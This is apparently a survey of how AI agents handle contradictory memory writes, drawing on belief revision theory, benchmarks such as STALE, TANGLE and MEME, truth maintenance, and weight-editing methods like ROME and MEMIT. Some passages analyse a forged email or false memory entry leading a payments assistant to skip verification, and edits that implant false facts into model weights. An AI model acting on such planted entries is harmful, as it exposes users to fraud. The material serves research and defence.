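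Dating the entries removes the difficulty. Katsuno and Mendelzon proposed attaching a time to each sentence, so that the store contains "exactly one of the two at t₁". Adding "book at t₁" then implies that there was no magazine at t₁, while adding "book at t₂" implies nothing about the magazine. Neither addition requires removing an old entry. Friedman and Halpern's *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* argues that revision requires static propositions but not a static world. "At time 0 the block is on the table" stays true wherever the block goes afterwards. When they replaced every proposition in an update system with dated versions, the result met all the requirements of AGM revision except that the agent's plausibility ranking need not be a complete ordering. Much of the difference between revision and update therefore lies in how the entries describe the world.

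Even when memories are dated, the agent must still work out what is true today. Friedman and Halpern point out that update, in Katsuno and Mendelzon's sense, attributes a surprising observation to the most recent change that could explain it, an assumption that can mislead the agent. An assistant that reasons this way would take today's email about account 9038 to mean that the supplier has only just switched accounts. If the supplier switched a month ago, the last payment went to the old account, and the assistant has no reason to look for it.

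Some changes are also impossible. In another of their examples, an agent thinks that Mr. Bond may be dead and then sees him alive. Since a dead person can't come back to life, the agent can only conclude that he was never dead. This suggests a test for memory entries. If no event could have turned the old value into the new one, the write is a correction. A new birthday must therefore be a correction, but a new address may mean that the person moved.

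The test will not settle every case. *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates* argues that revision and update cannot always be distinguished. In its example of Tweety, a bird that has healed, the same change in belief looks different from different points of view. One observation may also require both operations. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues describe an agent that goes to bed believing the lawn is dry and finds it wet in the morning. The agent revises its belief about the lawn, infers that it rained, and then updates its other beliefs to match, such as whether the road is dry.

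### Four hard cases

When a user recorded as vegetarian appears to have eaten steak, the case could fit any row of the table. The assistant may have wrongly inferred the diet from a few salad orders. The user may have given up vegetarianism, may eat meat only when traveling, or may have made an exception at a wedding. Or the steak may come from a restaurant bill that also covered a guest, in which case the bill only appears to contradict the user's own statement. The safest update is to record the dinner as a dated event and leave the older entry unchanged until the assistant can ask. If the older entry is wrong, a meat-eater gets a vegetarian lunch, which is a smaller mistake than giving a vegetarian meat.

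A stored preference for short answers does not conflict with a request for a long report, because the preference is a default and the request covers one task. The assistant should write the long report and keep the entry. If the user asks for such a report every month, the assistant can add to the entry that monthly reports should be long. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026), a benchmark for conflicts between an agent's memory and its written procedures, includes a stored preference for terse, single-sentence confirmations. The benchmark separates conflicts about format from conflicts about fact, with exactly one conflict per test case, and records which source the agent follows and whether it discloses the conflict. This separation makes sense because an agent can set aside a preference for one task without deciding that it was false.

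Suppose next that Clara says the project meeting is on Tuesday and David says it is on Thursday. If David adds that the meeting has moved, this is a change of state. There may also be two meetings. If neither is true, at least one colleague is wrong, and the time of the messages is weak evidence about which, because whoever wrote last may have been looking at an old invitation. Logicians use the term "merging" for combining two sources without giving either priority. A cautious merge would keep only that there is a meeting on Tuesday or Thursday. The assistant can keep both days free and ask the organizer.

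The supplier's account number is the most difficult case because a mistake costs money and the new entry may be fraudulent. The supplier may have changed banks, may have a second account for another currency, or may be correcting an old typing error, or a thief may have written the email. Until someone calls the supplier on a number the company already had, this is an unsettled disagreement, and the assistant should keep 4471 on record, mark 9038 as unconfirmed and pay neither. After the call, the assistant can reclassify the conflict as one of the other kinds, or reject the new entry if it was false. A system that classifies conflicts when new entries arrive therefore needs a way to change the label later.

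### When a consistent entry reverses a decision

An extension leaves every old entry standing, but it can still change what the agent does. In classical logic, a new premise never removes a conclusion:

if A ⊆ B, then Cn(A) ⊆ Cn(B)

Logicians call this property monotony. Agents that have to act mostly reason without it, because they rely on defaults. The payments assistant pays an invoice on its due date unless it knows of a reason not to, so its decision depends partly on what the store does not contain:

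- The company has approved the invoice, and it is due today. The assistant pays.
- The company has approved the invoice, it is due today, and the supplier is under investigation for fraud. The assistant holds the payment.

A new entry in an agent's memory can stop the agent from paying an invoice without making any earlier entry false. The invoice is still due, and the account still ends in 4471. Reasoning in which an added premise can cancel a conclusion is called non-monotonic.

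Often the cancellation is right. If the investigation is real, the company probably wants the payment held, and an entry saying "Invoice 212 is a duplicate of invoice 208" should stop a payment too. But a false entry can also change what the assistant does without contradicting anything in the store. For example, "The finance director has already phoned the supplier about its new bank details" could lead the assistant to skip the one check that would have exposed a forged email.

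A check that only compares new entries with stored ones will miss some of the writes that matter most to the agent's actions, because the agent also relies on defaults it hasn't stored. The assistant assumes by default that all is well with the supplier. If it had stored "There is no reason to hold payments to this supplier", news of the investigation would count as a contradiction. But defaults exist so that an agent doesn't have to store an endless list of such entries, such as "There is no court order", "There is no duplicate invoice" and "There is no pending refund".

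Memory systems seem to do very badly at a related task, recognizing that a previously valid answer has become uncertain. On *MEME*, a benchmark of 100 controlled episodes, six systems in their default configuration averaged 1.4% on this task, although they retrieved unchanging facts adequately. Better prompts and most stronger models did not close the gap.

### Background knowledge and wording

Whether a write is a contradiction depends partly on the agent's background knowledge. A write p is a contradiction if B ∪ T ∪ {p} is inconsistent, where B is the set of stored entries and T is the background knowledge. Adding to T can create contradictions but never remove them, because an inconsistent set stays inconsistent when more is added to it. If the stored account number for a supplier is 4471, writing 9038 is a contradiction only if T includes "The supplier has only one account".

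Two account numbers for the same supplier contradict each other only if the supplier has a single account. Many suppliers have one account for pounds and another for euros, and a system that allows only one value per field would delete a valid number when it stored the second. A system with too little background knowledge makes the opposite mistake and stores both numbers as if they were unrelated.

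Whether new information contradicts an entry depends just as much on how the entry is worded. If the user ate steak last night, that contradicts "The user never eats meat", but on an ordinary reading it is only an exception to "The user is vegetarian". It has no bearing on "The user said on 3 March that they were vegetarian", which stays true whatever they eat. Weaker entries are less likely to be contradicted, but they also give the agent less information. An assistant choosing a restaurant needs to know what the user eats now, and if its memory only records what the user said in March, it still has to infer their current diet.

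How a system divides information into entries also determines what it loses when new information contradicts an entry. In their lecture slides, Nebel, Wölfl and Hué compare a store with two entries, a and b, to a store with the single entry a ∧ b, and ask what happens when ¬a arrives. Like Abe's and Bob's beliefs, the two stores have the same logical consequences but can change differently. If an assistant stores "The client lives in Leeds and is allergic to nuts" as one entry and deletes it when the client moves to York, it also loses the record of the allergy.

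### Conflicts with no single answer

Most tests of memory conflicts have a right answer for the agent to find. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, built a benchmark, TANGLE, in which there is none. Its 541 cases involve 40 fictional people, and each case leaves out the one thing that would settle the conflict:

- In 193 cases, a preference depends on a context that the question does not mention. Someone asks for the fastest way to reach Greg about a work update, but Greg prefers to talk in person in one work setting and to get a detailed text in another.
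- In 121 cases, a person keeps adopting and abandoning a habit, such as a strict sleep schedule, so the latest state may not last.
- In 227 cases, sources disagree and their reliability is unclear. A written insurance policy requires one procedure for claims, for example, and a verbal exception of unknown authority allows another.

Habits that come and go keep changing state, so a memory entry with a single current value describes them badly.

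A model receives 8 to 11 relevant memories, six others on the same general topic, and an ordinary request. No single memory reveals the conclusion. Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, then grade the reply from 0 to 4 on each of five points: whether it identifies the conflict, explains its source, matches its confidence to the evidence, asks for the missing information, and sticks to what the memories contain. In the insurance case, a good reply would advise the user to preserve the evidence and get the exception confirmed in writing.

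None of the five models (GPT-4o, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5) reached an average of 15 out of 20 points. The average scores from the two graders, GPT-5.4 and Opus respectively, were 14.8 and 15.0 for conflicts of context, 11.9 and 11.6 for conflicts between sources, and 10.8 and 10.1 for unstable habits. Models were better at noticing a conflict than at acting on it, and every model did worst at asking for the missing information. On unstable habits, they scored about 3.5 out of 4 for sticking to the memories, but about 0.7 for asking and between 0.7 and 1.0 for confidence. They could accurately describe how someone had dropped a routine several times, then recommend the routine without allowing for the person dropping it again.

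Every case in TANGLE lacks a single answer, so a model that hedged and asked questions about everything would never be wrong to do so. The scores therefore reflect how a model behaves under real uncertainty, but provide little evidence of whether it can tell such cases from conflicts with a clear answer.

Yang and colleagues also varied the number of irrelevant memories on a subset of 60 cases. Going from none to six lowered the average total score from 13.3 to 12.6 with GPT-5.4 as the grader and from 13.4 to 12.5 with Opus. The drop was small but consistent, even though the added memories contradicted nothing.

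Larger losses occurred earlier, when memory systems built the store themselves from dialogues averaging about 64 sessions per person. Letta preserved the whole conflict in 91.7% of cases, Mem0 in 69.1%, A-Mem in 47.0% and MemOS in 46.2%. The systems often kept the facts about the topic but lost the context, the date or the source. A model that reads only one of two conflicting claims can give a sensible, confident answer, but it cannot detect that there is a conflict to ask about.

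Fixed rules did not solve the problem. Taking the most recent value, the majority value or the value from a preferred source always produces an answer, even though no answer was justified in these cases. Majority voting also tied in 28.0% of the context cases. A detector that looked for opposing words found only 18.1% of the conflicts.

The group's own method has the model decide what is uncertain before replying, then choose among six actions: commit to an answer, give a conditional one, ask, verify, defer, or suggest a trial the user can easily reverse. It tells the model to pick the least cautious action the evidence justifies and to be more careful when a mistake would do more harm. All three models tested matched their actions to the evidence better with this method. Claude Sonnet 5 also covered more of what the user needed for the decision, but Gemini 3.1 Pro covered less, so its overall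 result barely changed.

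## Contradictions that no one states

A user tells an assistant that they enjoy cycling to work every day. Months later, the user mentions breaking a leg at basketball and asks how to recover. The second message does not mention cycling, but an assistant that plans the user's commute the next day should not suggest the bike. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce what it calls implicit conflict, and presents a benchmark that measures how often language models and memory systems miss it.

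### Two conditions

Suppose an old message m_o supports a belief v_o(a), where a is some attribute of the user, such as how they commute, and v_o is its value. A new message m_n is in implicit conflict with that belief under two conditions. It must rule the belief out, given world knowledge K:

m_n ⊨_K ¬v_o(a)

And no message after m_o, including m_n, may state outright that the belief is out of date. "I no longer cycle" or "actually, I take the bus now" would make the conflict explicit. The formula is the ordinary test for a contradiction, with K as the background knowledge, so implicit conflicts differ from other contradictions only in wording.

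Some of the cases do not strictly fit the formula. In one, a user has got used to living in Portland and later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, after relentless dry heat drove it indoors. The user has probably moved, but a long stay with relatives in Arizona would explain the scorpion just as well. The grading partly allows for this, since a reply to a direct question passes if it acknowledges that the old belief may no longer hold.

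Chao and colleagues divide implicit conflicts into two types. In a same-attribute conflict, both messages concern the same attribute, as when a user who said they lived in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In a propagated conflict, the new message changes a different attribute that the old belief depended on, so the belief no longer holds. The broken leg, for example, changes the user's health, which rules out the cycling commute.

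### Why similarity search misses propagated conflicts

A memory system that relies on similarity search can miss a propagated conflict both when it stores a memory and when it retrieves one. When it stores the broken leg, it looks up the most similar entries, which are likely to be about basketball, doctors or earlier injuries. If the cycling entry is not among them, the model that decides what to change never reads it. Later, when the user asks how to get to the office, the search ranks the cycling entry above the injury because the cycling entry is about commuting.

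Embeddings help when two texts express the same thing in different words, but a broken leg conflicts with a bike commute because of a fact neither text states, which is that people can't cycle with a broken leg. Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, point out that the newer evidence often shares no wording with either the question or the old entry. For example, a remark about a new lease can imply a move without naming a city. They improved a word-based search by reserving places for any message that reported a change in the user's life, whatever the question, and then looking for earlier statements that the change might affect. On a development sample, the share of cases in which the search found both the old and the new evidence rose from 12.5% to 70.8%. Across all of STALE, it was 58.0%.

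### What STALE measures

STALE contains 400 conflict scenarios, half of them same-attribute and half propagated. Language models wrote each scenario's pair of messages, starting from a list of 104 everyday attributes such as pets, debts and bedtimes, and researchers reviewed and edited them. The two messages appear in separate conversations within a history of 50 conversations, about 150,000 tokens in total. The other 48 are unrelated, and the researchers filtered them so that none would reveal the change.

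Three questions follow each history, which makes 1,200 in all. For a user with a leg in a cast who used to cycle ten miles to the office, they are roughly these:

- State resolution: Does the user still commute by bike?
- Premise resistance: Since the user enjoys the daily ride, which new scenic route could they take tomorrow?
- Implicit policy adaptation: The user has to be at the office for a meeting tomorrow morning. What is the best way to get there?

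A model passes the second question if it challenges the premise or takes the injury into account, and the third if its plan suits someone who can't cycle. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite graded the replies. It agreed with human graders on 95.8% of 240 sampled replies, and in most of the disagreements it failed a reply that the humans passed.

The table gives the percentage of replies that passed. The row for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *STALE and CUP-Mem*, the group's code repository, which lists slightly more results than the paper.

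| System | Overall | Direct question: same attribute | Direct question: propagated | False premise: same attribute | False premise: propagated | Open request: same attribute | Open request: propagated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.2 | 92.0 | 69.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 31.3 | 76.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39.0 | 23.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.3 | 50.5 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 42.5 | 36.5 |
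| GPT-5.4 | 15.7 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 |
| LightMem | 17.8 | 52.5 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 7.5 |
| Mem0 | 8.3 | 17.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.7 | 30.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 1.5 |
| CUPMEM | 68.0 | 91.0 | 89.0 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 32.0 | 43.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best existing model, at 55.2% overall. On same-attribute conflicts, it was right 92% of the time when asked directly but only 30% when the question assumed the old state, although the history contained the same evidence. It did worse on propagated conflicts for all three questions. The false-premise scores may partly reflect a habit of doing what a question asks. Chao's group acknowledges that the benchmark cannot separate this from a failure to revise beliefs, but either one could give a user the wrong route to work.

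Adding a memory system helped little. The group tested five existing systems, all running on GPT-4o-mini, and only LightMem beat the plain model. The comparison is a bit unfair to the memory systems. The full history did not fit into GPT-4o-mini's context window, so the group shortened it for the plain model by removing unrelated conversations and always kept the two that mattered.

Every question in STALE concerns a belief that has become outdated, so the benchmark does not test whether a memory system wrongly changes valid entries.

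### Evidence that is stored but not used

LightMem did best among the existing memory systems, so Chao and colleagues traced where it failed. When a new message arrived, LightMem retrieved the old evidence among its top three entries in 60.5% of cases, even though half the scenarios are of a kind that similarity search handles badly. But it marked only 3.3% of those retrieved entries as needing a change, so it revised the outdated belief in about 2% of all cases. When it didn't, the old and new entries both stayed in the store.

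The problem continued when LightMem answered questions. For 77.5% of the direct and false-premise questions, the 20 entries it retrieved included the new evidence. Even then, it failed 56.1% of the direct questions and 99.0% of those with a false premise. In one trace, a user had moved from Seattle to Austin. LightMem correctly answered that the user no longer lived in Seattle, but when asked for neighborhood resources in Seattle, it supplied them. In that search, the Seattle entry ranked first and the highest-ranked Austin entry was tenth.

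*Operative Contexts* distinguishes stored memory from operative context, the information that guides an agent's behavior. In the trace, the move to Austin was in stored memory, but the operative context still placed the user in Seattle. The paper uses the term "silent contextual misalignment" for cases where outdated, uncertain or wrongly scoped information guides an action without the user seeing it. It proposes letting users inspect and contest the context an agent is working from. If the assistant had begun with "I'm assuming you still live in Seattle", the user could have corrected it in one line.

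### CUPMEM: deciding when the new evidence arrives

Chao's group also built a prototype, CUPMEM, that settles conflicts when it writes to the store, so that less depends on the answering model. It divides a user's life into ten domains, such as "health and mobility" and "routine and transport", and divides each domain into slots. Some slots, such as the current way of commuting, normally hold one value, while others can hold several. After each session, CUPMEM goes through these steps:

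1. A language model picks out statements that bear on the user's current state and assigns each to a slot. The broken leg goes under health and mobility.
2. The system compares each statement with the entries already in that slot, then adds it, refines or replaces an entry, or does nothing.
3. It searches for older entries elsewhere that the change may have undermined. A model predicts which other slots are likely to be affected, and for a broken leg these should include the commute.
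4. A model gives a verdict on each entry found: keep, stale, replace or unknown. It chooses "unknown" when the old value is no longer safe to use but nothing establishes a new one. Nobody has said how the user now gets to work, so the commute slot could well end up unknown.
5. When a question comes in, the system works out what it presupposes and checks this against the verdicts. The answering model may treat active entries as current, but stale ones only as history.

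In symbols, the set of older entries to examine is

C_t = {i ∈ A_{t−1} : z_i ∈ Direct(Δ_t) ∪ Affected(Δ_t, Ω)} ∪ Global_k(Δ_t, A_{t−1})

Here A_{t−1} is the set of active entries before the session, z_i is the slot of entry i, Δ_t is the set of new statements and Ω is the scheme of slots. Direct gives the slots that the new statements touch, and Affected gives the slots that the model predicts those statements will disturb. Global_k adds a limited number of entries from anywhere in the store, in case the prediction missed something. The cycling entry gets into C_t through Affected, even though it doesn't resemble the message about the leg.

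CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of its advantage over Gemini 3.1 Pro came from questions with a false premise, where CUPMEM passed 78% and 75% for the two kinds of conflict. On open requests it passed 32% and 43%, well below Gemini. CUPMEM cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem.

The 68.0% calls for some caution because the same people built STALE and CUPMEM. They fixed the slots before the evaluation and did not derive them from the benchmark's list of attributes. But they designed CUPMEM to repair failures they had found on STALE, and the slots cover the same everyday matters as the scenarios. An assistant for a software project or an accounts department would need different slots. STALE also does not penalize a system for retiring valid entries, so the score does not show how often CUPMEM retires them.

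A second group has since run CUPMEM with a newer model, from the Qwen3.5 family. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned STALE's propagated conflicts into a team task, in which one agent leaves, four others change the shared plans, and the first agent returns. On 60 such episodes, CUPMEM scored 80.6% overall and 75% on open requests. The protocol differs from the original, but the result suggests that much of the earlier weakness on open requests came from GPT-4o-mini. CUPMEM used about two million tokens per episode, roughly nine times as many as the methods that used the fewest.

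### Newer results on STALE

The models in the table date from spring 2026 or earlier, and later scores are higher. Sun and He used Claude Sonnet 5 to draft replies for all 400 scenarios. The drafts scored 39.5% with retrieval alone and 73.6% with StateAuditor, their system that checks each draft and repairs it if necessary. On open requests in propagated conflicts, the score with StateAuditor was 75.5%.

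StateAuditor checks the claims in a draft, but it also uses the memory to list what has changed about the user and tests whether the draft fits each current value. Most fact-checkers only list the draft's claims and check each one, so they can miss assumptions the draft doesn't state. For example, a weekend plan can depend on the user living in Seattle without mentioning Seattle. Even with GPT-5.5 as the checker, checking claims alone caught only 38% of the outdated assumptions behind replies to open requests.

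Sun and He also measured false alarms. The full system rewrote 80% of replies in conversations without any conflict, mostly to add questions the user didn't need. A version that only made repairs rewrote 3% and still scored 72.3% on STALE. On a harder set of 120 scenarios, written by a different model, StateAuditor did not improve accuracy.

The model matters at least as much as the memory method. In the main comparison by Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, their method scored 88.8% on propagated conflicts with Gemini 3 Flash, but 52.3% with Qwen3.5 and 54.4% with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

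### When the dependency is stated

STALE requires the model to use common sense to connect a leg with a commute. *MEME* removes that difficulty by stating the dependency in the conversation. A user might say that if their health condition changes to high blood pressure, they will switch to a medication called Thrynexol (an invented name, so that the model can't rely on what it learned in training). Later the user reports high blood pressure, and the model must say which medication they take. The user never stated the answer, but it follows from the rule and the report.

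Let v be the fact in question and v_i the fact it depends on. After v_i changes to v_i*, the right answer is

v* = φ_v(v_i*) if the conversation gave a rule φ_v, and v* = ⊥ if it did not

In the benchmark, Cascade is the case with a rule and Absence is the case without one. In Absence, the right answer is "uncertain", written ⊥. For example, a user says that their commute time depends on where they live, then moves and does not mention the new time. A system gets credit only if it also gave the right answer before the change, so one that always answers "uncertain" scores nothing.

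The six memory systems that averaged 1.4% on Absence averaged only 2.9% on Cascade. Most had stored both the rule and the change. Some failed to retrieve the change, and others retrieved it but still gave the old value. Retrieving more entries did not help with Cascade. When raw retrieval returned 20 or 40 chunks, the model had both pieces of evidence in 45% of its Cascade failures and 84% of its Absence failures.

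One configuration did much better, reaching 32% on Cascade and 59% on Absence in a subset of 20 episodes. It kept all its notes in a single text file, which Claude Opus 4.7 maintained. Opus recorded each fact along with what the fact depended on. When a fact changed, Opus looked for notes that named it and rewrote them, so a later search found the new value directly. The same model gave almost no improvement in Mem0 or Graphiti, because both break text into short facts and lose the "this depends on" wording. Running the file-based agent with Opus cost about 70 times as much as running it with the small default model, and the agent got worse at recalling exact facts.

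In *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Flash only the relevant evidence, in chronological order, and it answered 82% of Cascade questions and 92% of Absence questions correctly. Given the whole conversation, it answered 48% and 24% correctly. When it used one of eight memory systems instead, it answered 4% to 9% of Cascade questions correctly with most of them and 3% with the worst. GPT-4o-mini answered only 2% of Cascade questions correctly even with the right evidence. A capable model can therefore often work out the consequences of a change when it is given the right entries together, but similarity search rarely retrieves them together.

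### Truth maintenance

Jon Doyle described a method for tracking such dependencies in *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979), six years before the AGM paper. In his program, a reasoner draws conclusions and a truth maintenance system records the reasons for each one. When the reasoner withdraws a belief, the truth maintenance system finds every conclusion that depended on it.

Each belief has one or more justifications and a label, which is "in" if the program currently holds the belief and "out" if it doesn't. A justification has two lists of beliefs, I and O. It is valid when every belief in I is labeled "in" and every belief in O is labeled "out". A belief is labeled "in" if it has at least one valid justification.

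Suppose the payments assistant believes that a supplier is based in Leeds, infers that the supplier invoices in pounds, and infers from this that it should pay from the sterling account. If the supplier turns out to be in Hamburg, the first belief goes out. The second then loses its justification and goes out, and so does the third. But if a contract also specifies pounds, the second belief has another justification, so the second and third both stay in.

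The list O handles defaults. For example, the justification for "Pay invoice 212" can require the approval and the due date to be in and "The supplier is under investigation" to be out. If the agent later learns of an investigation, the justification becomes invalid, although the news contradicts no entry.

The system must also prevent beliefs from supporting each other in a circle. If an agent's rule depends on a lesson, and the lesson depends only on the rule, the system should retract both once their outside support is gone.

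A later version by Johan de Kleer (1986) labels each belief with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. This suits unsettled disagreements because an agent can work out what follows if the account number ends in 4471 and what follows if it ends in 9038, without choosing between them.

Truth maintenance complements belief revision theory, which deals more with the conditions a revised set of beliefs must meet than with how to keep track of the reasons for those beliefs. Almeida and Casals describe the systems of that period as practical to run but lacking a systematic theory of rational change.

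### What truth maintenance needs from a free-text store

Most agents store sentences without the reasons for them. To use Doyle's method, an agent would have to record what each entry is based on when it writes the entry. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) lists the source, object, version and reason behind each claim. Each entry would also have to hold a single fact, so that the agent could withdraw that fact without withdrawing others.

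Following known dependencies between beliefs is the easy part. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) reports that, given the true dependencies, its system found every belief affected by a change in two tests, including those affected indirectly, and that each query took less than a microsecond.

Identifying what an entry actually depends on is much harder. An agent could log which entries it had read before it wrote a new one, but *MemShift* (2026) notes that such a log only approximates the new entry's dependencies. The agent may have read ten entries and used two, or relied on general knowledge that appears in none of them. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), a model extracts the justifications from dialogue, but it has access to only a limited part of the store, so it could miss a reason recorded elsewhere. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) warns that wrong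 judgments about dependency can cause both missed and unnecessary revisions.

The broken leg also shows that Doyle's method can propagate a change only along recorded links. The cycling entry rests on the user having said it, which is still true after the injury. The entry also depends on the user being fit to ride, the bike not being stolen and the office not moving, but nobody would think to record those conditions. CUPMEM tries to guess such links when a change arrives by predicting which slots it affects.

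There is also little evidence so far that propagation improves an agent's answers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, built a truth maintenance system for memories in ordinary language and tested it on 300 questions. It answered 99% correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative, but it received the dependency links from the benchmark's annotations and the alternative did not. Switching off propagation raised errors only from 3 to 11, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). Each case had only six old memories, so the answering model usually received the new evidence even without propagation. A store with thousands of entries would be a better test.

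Withdrawing an entry also leaves the agent without a conclusion it may still need. *MemShift* points out that databases benefit from invalidation because their rebuild is deterministic, meaning that recomputing a withdrawn result gives the same answer every time. A language model, however, may reach a different conclusion from the same records when it works out the supplier's currency again.

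## Contradictory edits to a model's weights

A memory store holds the supplier's account number in one place, where a program can find and replace it. A fact that a language model learned in training is instead spread over weights that also help produce the model's other answers. Knowledge editing tries to change such a fact by making targeted changes to the weights. Most of these edits are contradictory writes, since they replace an answer the model already gives. An agent that keeps its memory in text doesn't need them, but research on these edits includes a direct comparison between adding facts and contradicting them.

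### ROME and MEMIT

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for where a model stores a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". Then they restored the model's original internal states one at a time. Restoring some of the middle-layer states at the last token of the subject's name did a lot to bring back the right answer.

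The group treated one weight matrix W in such a layer as a memory that turns keys into values. A key k is a list of numbers that represents a subject, and the value Wk represents what the model recalls about it. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), computes the subject's key k\* by averaging over several contexts. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model give the new answer, and changes the matrix so that k\* produces v\*:

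Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C, which the group estimated from Wikipedia, describes how keys are distributed in ordinary text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output shifts by Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, which is usually not zero. Suppose C is the identity matrix, so it drops out, and k\* is (1, 0). A subject with the key (0, 1) keeps its old value, but a subject with the key (0.6, 0.8) gets 60% of the change. The factor C⁻¹ keeps the total shift over typical keys as small as possible, but the values of some subjects can still change.

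The group tested ROME on false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". After a single edit to GPT-2 XL, the false answer was more probable than the true one in every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was reworded. The edit did little harm to similar subjects that should not have changed. For these, the true answer was still more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning, which continues training on the new statement, lowered that figure to 40.4%. But ROME edits only one fact at a time, and only in one direction. Editing a fact about the Space Needle does not change the model's answer when it is asked for Seattle's iconic landmark.

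Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to thousands of facts with MEMIT, which solves for all of them together:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Δ is the change to the matrix, K₁ contains the keys of the new facts, R is the gap between the values the matrix now gives for them and the values it should give, and C₀ represents the keys already in use. ROME stores its single new association exactly, whereas MEMIT balances new associations against old ones. Giving C₀ more weight preserves the old associations better but makes the matrix store the new ones less exactly. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six of them in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. After one batch of 10,000 facts, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. After 10,000 successive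 ROME edits instead, it gave the new answer 21.0% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts was 0.9%.

MEMIT's definition of a batch excludes conflicting requests, so no two facts in it can give the same subject different values for the same property. But an agent gets its facts over weeks, and the same fact can change twice. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied ROME and MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time. As edits accumulated, each new one affected neighboring facts more. The model also forgot earlier edits, almost three times as many with ROME as with MEMIT. Later editors were designed for long sequences of edits. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) takes AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit as representative of current editors. AlphaEdit, for example, restricts each change to directions that have almost no effect on a sample of existing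 keys.

### Consequences that do not follow

If an edit changes Lionel Messi's team in a model, his league and country of residence may have to change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these changes ripple effects. They also separate modifying a fact the model already holds from injecting one it lacks, which is close to the distinction between contradiction and extension. For example, a new date of birth has to replace the old one, while a new sibling is added to the siblings already known.

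Their benchmark checks whether an edited model draws logical consequences, combines the new fact with others, applies it to the subject's other names, and keeps the facts that should not change. It counts only edits that succeeded and questions that the model answered correctly beforehand. Even so, models edited with ROME, MEMIT or a third method, MEND, averaged only 38% to 66% accuracy. They nearly always applied the edit to the subject's other names. Logical consequences were much harder, especially for famous subjects, which have more facts connected to them. GPT-J edited with ROME got 53.8% of these right for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for famous ones.

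The best results came from starting the prompt with the new fact, in the form "Imagine that ...", without changing the weights. On LLaMA, a model with 7 billion weights, this scored 29 points higher than ROME on average.

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* measured a weaker kind of consequence, where one fact makes another more likely without guaranteeing it. The researchers trained a small model from scratch on sentences about an invented world in which, for example, a person's place of education affects their probable occupation. A Bayesian model fitted to the same sentences supplied the right answers after each edit. One edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The edited model learned the new school but kept the old occupation. Across all the edits that should have changed a related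 answer, the model gave the requested fact 100% of the time and the right related answer 1% of the time. With only 83 million weights, the model lacked some basic logical abilities, so a larger one might do better.

### Decline after many edits

Early tests often made editing look more successful than it would be in practice. *EtCon* (2025) describes a more realistic procedure, in which the edited model reasons step by step and writes a complete answer, and a stronger model judges whether the answer is correct.

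In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) also had the model write full answers and used a second model to judge them. They tested models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Every method that changed the weights fell well short of the near-perfect scores in earlier papers, even after a single edit. After repeated edits, ROME, MEND and most others dropped to almost zero on every measure. AlphaEdit did much better. On Llama-3.1-8B, it gave the new answer 69.5% of the time, or 55.5% when the question was reworded, but it scored only 8.4% on unrelated facts and 8.6% on consequences.

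The low score on unrelated facts overstates the damage from editing, because the unedited models also did badly on those questions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, scored 15.5% before any edit and 8.0% after AlphaEdit's full sequence, a loss of about half. With SCR, which stores new facts as text and retrieves them when needed, the model kept the full 15.5% and gave the new answer 90% of the time. Answers are slower with SCR because the model has to search for the text and read it.

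Ren and colleagues explain the decline by the uneven way models use their internal space. A model's internal states vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If an edit shifts the states by c_k in direction k, the size of the shift relative to the normal signal is

R_k = √n · |c_k| / σ_k

where n is the number of sample inputs and σ_k measures how much the states normally vary in that direction. A shift that would be negligible in a strong direction can swamp a weak one, and shifts in the same direction add up over many edits. The group presents this as a hypothesis. For ROME and MEMIT, larger distortion did go with worse results, but for AlphaEdit the correlation was not significant, so the theory explains the older methods better than the more robust one.

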